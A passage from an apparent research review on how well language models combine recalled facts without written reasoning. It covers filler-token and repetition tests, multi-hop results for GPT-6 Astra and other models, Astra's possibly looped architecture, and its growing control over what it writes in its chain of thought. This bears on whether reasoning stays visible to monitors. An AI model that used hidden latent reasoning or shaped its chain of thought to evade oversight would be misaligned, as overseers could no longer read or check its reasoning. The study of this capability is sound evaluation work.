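The pattern does not hold at four hops. If Gemini succeeded 60 percent of the time at each hop after the first, it would answer about 22 percent of four-hop questions correctly, but it answered far fewer. It may do worse because it runs out of layers before finishing a longer chain. The four-hop questions also use a different mix of templates, so they could be harder for other reasons.

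### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens raised Gemini's two-hop score by 14 percentage points and nearly doubled its three-hop score. The filler is fixed in advance, so the model can't write the bridge entity there. But it processes every filler token before it answers, and its internal states at those positions can hold partial results that the model can use at later positions.

Extra tokens let an ordinary language model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers. The number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the model can take before the first word of its answer. This may be why filler helped with two- and three-hop questions but didn't make four-hop questions manageable.

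An answer after filler still counts as latent, because the model wrote no intermediate step. Redwood Research considers the scores with filler more relevant to safety, because a model in normal use usually has other text that could serve the same purpose. The scores without filler are better for comparisons with older results, because Yang and colleagues used no filler.

Repeating the question several times improved performance about as much as filler did. In a related test, Redwood Research asked Opus 4.5 for the sum of two recalled numbers without worked examples. Accuracy was 64.7 percent when the question appeared once and 84.7 percent when it appeared five times. Redwood Research doesn't know why repetition helped so much. It may have helped because the model can process the later copies with the whole question already in context.

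Filler tokens don't always improve accuracy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) tested them on Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but adding just ten lowered its accuracy on numerical questions about strategic scheming by 14 points. Researchers therefore need to try several amounts of filler before concluding that a model can't answer a type of question.

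### Missing knowledge in the older models

Redwood Research tested Opus 4.5 on the individual facts, and the model answered 99.7 percent of these single-hop questions correctly. If it recalls each fact in a two-hop question that reliably, it can recall both in about 99 percent of cases, so missing knowledge can explain very few of its two-hop errors.

Redwood Research reports this check only for Opus 4.5. The scores in the table are shares of all questions, including those whose facts the model may not know, so they don't measure latent composability. GPT-4's low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as failed composition.

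Suppose GPT-4 answers correctly only when it has learned both facts. If it had learned both for 60 percent of the questions, its accuracy on those questions would be about 16 percent. If it had learned both for only 30 percent, that accuracy would be about 32 percent, which is as high as Opus 4's score on all questions.

Part of the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro could therefore come from better knowledge. Better knowledge could explain all of it only if GPT-4 knew both facts for just one question in six or so and answered 60 percent of those correctly, which works out to about 9.7 percent of all questions. Such limited knowledge seems unlikely for atomic numbers and US states, but less so for award winners. The comparison with more familiar facts suggested that scores also depend on how well a model recalls the particular facts used.

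### The extra addition

Questions about award winners also require the model to add a number to 1900. A model could recall both facts and still fail because it got the year wrong.

Adding a two-digit number to 1900 is easy, because it just puts "19" in front of the number. The addition also doesn't seem to have made questions hard for Gemini. Redwood Research lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini answered correctly with filler and ten that it got wrong. Eight of the correct ones contain "1900 +", but only one of the wrong ones does. Many of the wrong ones involve the order in which states joined the union, so that fact may be harder to use than the addition. But Redwood Research saw no strong pattern in these lists, and 20 examples are too few to be sure.

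Redwood Research's related tests separate addition from composition more clearly. In the easier version, the model recalls two numbers and gives their sum. In the harder version, it names the element whose atomic number is that sum.

| What the question asks for | Opus 4.5, five repeats | Gemini 3 Pro, filler |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| The element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

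The models could usually recall two numbers and add them. Opus 4.5 can also recall which element has a given atomic number, but it could rarely find the element from a sum it had just computed. The harder version doesn't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets aren't perfectly matched. Even so, the drop of 78 percentage points is hard to explain except as a failure to use one result as the input to the next step.

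Results on a single question can misrepresent how well a model combines facts without written reasoning. Redwood Research also asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler, more than twice its rate on the full set of such questions. Opus 4.5 answered incorrectly in all 128 attempts.

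### Naming the entities one at a time

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He ran each prompt at least 20 times and a couple of them 50 times, for 540 samples per model. The prompts told the models to give the answer as their first token, and the service reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

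One question starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model must find the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor the capital's airport is named after. It must then count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani also asked shorter versions that supplied the city, the river or the capital.

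| Where the question starts | Steps left | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra was always right when the question named Belgrade, so it had the facts for the last three steps and could combine them. When the question named only the Danube, Astra failed 30 percent of the time, probably because it didn't reliably identify Belgrade. Naming Ulm instead of the Danube made little difference, with 31 correct answers out of 50 (62 percent) for Ulm and 35 (70 percent) for the Danube.

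The largest drop came from replacing "Ulm" with a description of Einstein's birth city. If each step succeeded or failed independently, Astra would have found Ulm only 20/62, or 32 percent, of the time. Astra probably knows where Einstein was born, so it more likely failed because it couldn't finish a chain of six steps, whichever step came first.

To check this, researchers could ask Astra only for the longest river through Einstein's birth city. If it always answered "the Danube", the length of the full chain would be the likely problem. They should also ask which capital is farthest downstream on the Danube, because Subramani's shorter versions don't test that fact on its own.

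Another pair of Subramani's questions shows that longer chains aren't always harder. He asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. In a longer version, the model had to identify Japan from its flag and then identify Japan's national drink before finding the grain. Astra answered both versions correctly every time, while Sol scored 0 percent on the shorter version and 5 percent on the longer.

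Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized them, but it could still use shortcuts. Few airports that serve a capital are named after inventors, so the words about the airport might suggest the right inventor even without the river. If Astra relied only on this clue, however, naming the earlier entities shouldn't have helped.

The answers are also easier to guess than in Redwood Research's dataset. Most surnames have 4 to 10 letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. Astra's 20 percent on the longest version is 4 correct answers out of 20, so some or all could be guesses. Ablated prompts would help show how often each model can answer from the clues alone.

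Subramani calls the test unsystematic and suggests that someone else repeat it with more models and error bars. Asking one question 50 times gives a good estimate for that question, but 24 prompts are too few to show how often a model combines facts in general. He estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He says the hop counts in his charts may be off by one.

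### Does Astra's architecture explain the improvement?

Subramani suggests that Astra does better because it is a looped model, like the small one that did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A looped model runs through the same layers more than once, so it would have more than one chance to recall facts stored in its early layers.

The claim about Astra's design comes from a report in the technology publication The Information, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticized the report for causing undue alarm, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their statement implies that Astra uses some looping but doesn't specify how much.

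In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Neither the system card nor OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) attributes this to looping, and the overview doesn't mention a looped architecture.

OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and that this control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture are not specifically responsible for the increased control, but that doesn't rule out looping as a cause of better latent reasoning.

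Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model without loops could have the same advantage. Researchers would need to compare looped and ordinary models trained on the same facts, as Zhang and colleagues did, to tell whether the advantage comes from looping or from added computation. Subramani's comparison of Astra and Sol can't settle this, because the two models may differ in size and training as well as design.

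OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, so outside researchers will have to keep telling the model not to reason and checking the reasoning token count that OpenAI reports.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer questions without written reasoning, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The horizon was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. This range is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten benchmarks, and the estimate assumes that it would score zero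 on ten invented benchmarks with longer tasks.

Time horizons don't isolate composition, because the benchmarks also test mathematics, coding, puzzles and factual recall. A model can improve its horizon by getting better at arithmetic without combining recalled facts any more often. The suite does include a chained lookup task. Astra correctly answered all of its questions with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent correctly. If the prompt supplies the values to look up, as the task's name suggests, Astra's perfect score doesn't show that it can recall and combine ten facts.
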